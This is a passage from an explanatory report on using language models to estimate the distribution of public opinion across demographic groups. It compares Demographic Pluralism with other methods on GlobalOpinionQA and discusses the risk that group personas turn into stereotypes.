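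For each remaining group, a language model writes a persona and several perspectives on the question. The program gives the answering model each perspective with the survey question and records the probability of each option as the first token. It averages these distributions within each group and then across groups to estimate public opinion. A developer could sample answers from this estimate.

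The next table gives average Jensen–Shannon distances over 28,763 question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA. Modular Pluralism is an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
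| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

The improvement is consistent, but the distances are still large. On the European Union question, a model that gave every answer equally often would score 0.31 with natural logarithms or 0.38 with base-2 logarithms.

Weighting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting each by its estimated population share, even though only the true shares are correct when every group's distribution is right. Wu and colleagues found that estimates for larger groups tended to have larger errors, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst estimates. They do not recommend equal weights as a general rule.

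Averaging many predictions also flattens them, which can by itself bring an overconfident model closer to survey results. Flattening probably explains some of the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it, because varied viewpoints without demographic details generally did worse, and predictions stayed concentrated on questions where the public largely agreed.

On questions kept out of training, the method beat a model fine-tuned on real opinion shares with three of the four base models. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning did clearly better, scoring 0.217 against 0.292 (lower is better). With Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning scored 0.539, much worse than the 0.394 from naming the country in the prompt. That looks more like a failed training run than evidence that opinion data are of little use.

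### Stereotypes and disagreement within groups

The main objection to building models from groups is that a label such as "older rural woman" can lead a model to caricature the people it describes. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model to answer as a Russian would, it exaggerated Russian opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models portrayed the differences between groups as twice their real size. Halpern and colleagues add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that their preferences change with the context. Dividing people into finer groups doesn't solve this, because each group then has too little data.

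In the Pew climate survey, 87% of American liberals and 28% of conservatives worried about personal harm. A model that gave each group only its majority view would represent every liberal as worried and every conservative as unworried. If the groups were equally large, the combined figure would be only 7.5 points too low, at 50% instead of 57.5%, but the model would misrepresent 13% of liberals and 28% of conservatives.

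EM-DPO infers groups from people's choices, so nobody has to assume what a demographic group believes. It still simplifies by sorting people into discrete types. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation in psychometrics and economics. Halpern and colleagues drop groups entirely, but then can't tell what share of people puts each answer first.

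Wu and colleagues keep the labels but give each group several perspectives. To check the result, they used individual survey responses to reconstruct the real opinions of 79% of their groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from a group's real opinions fell from 0.381 with one perspective per group to 0.267 with several. This is good evidence that using only one perspective per group is a large part of the problem. It doesn't show that the personas are free of stereotypes, as they acknowledge, and their plausibility filter could exclude real people, such as members of a small religious community within an ethnic group that mostly follows another faith. They advise developers to audit harms to subgroups, involve the people concerned and not use the estimates in place of surveys.

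The objection is therefore strongest against methods that give each group a single opinion. It is weaker against methods that give each group a distribution of opinions and test that distribution on real respondents, though these tests also need group labels.
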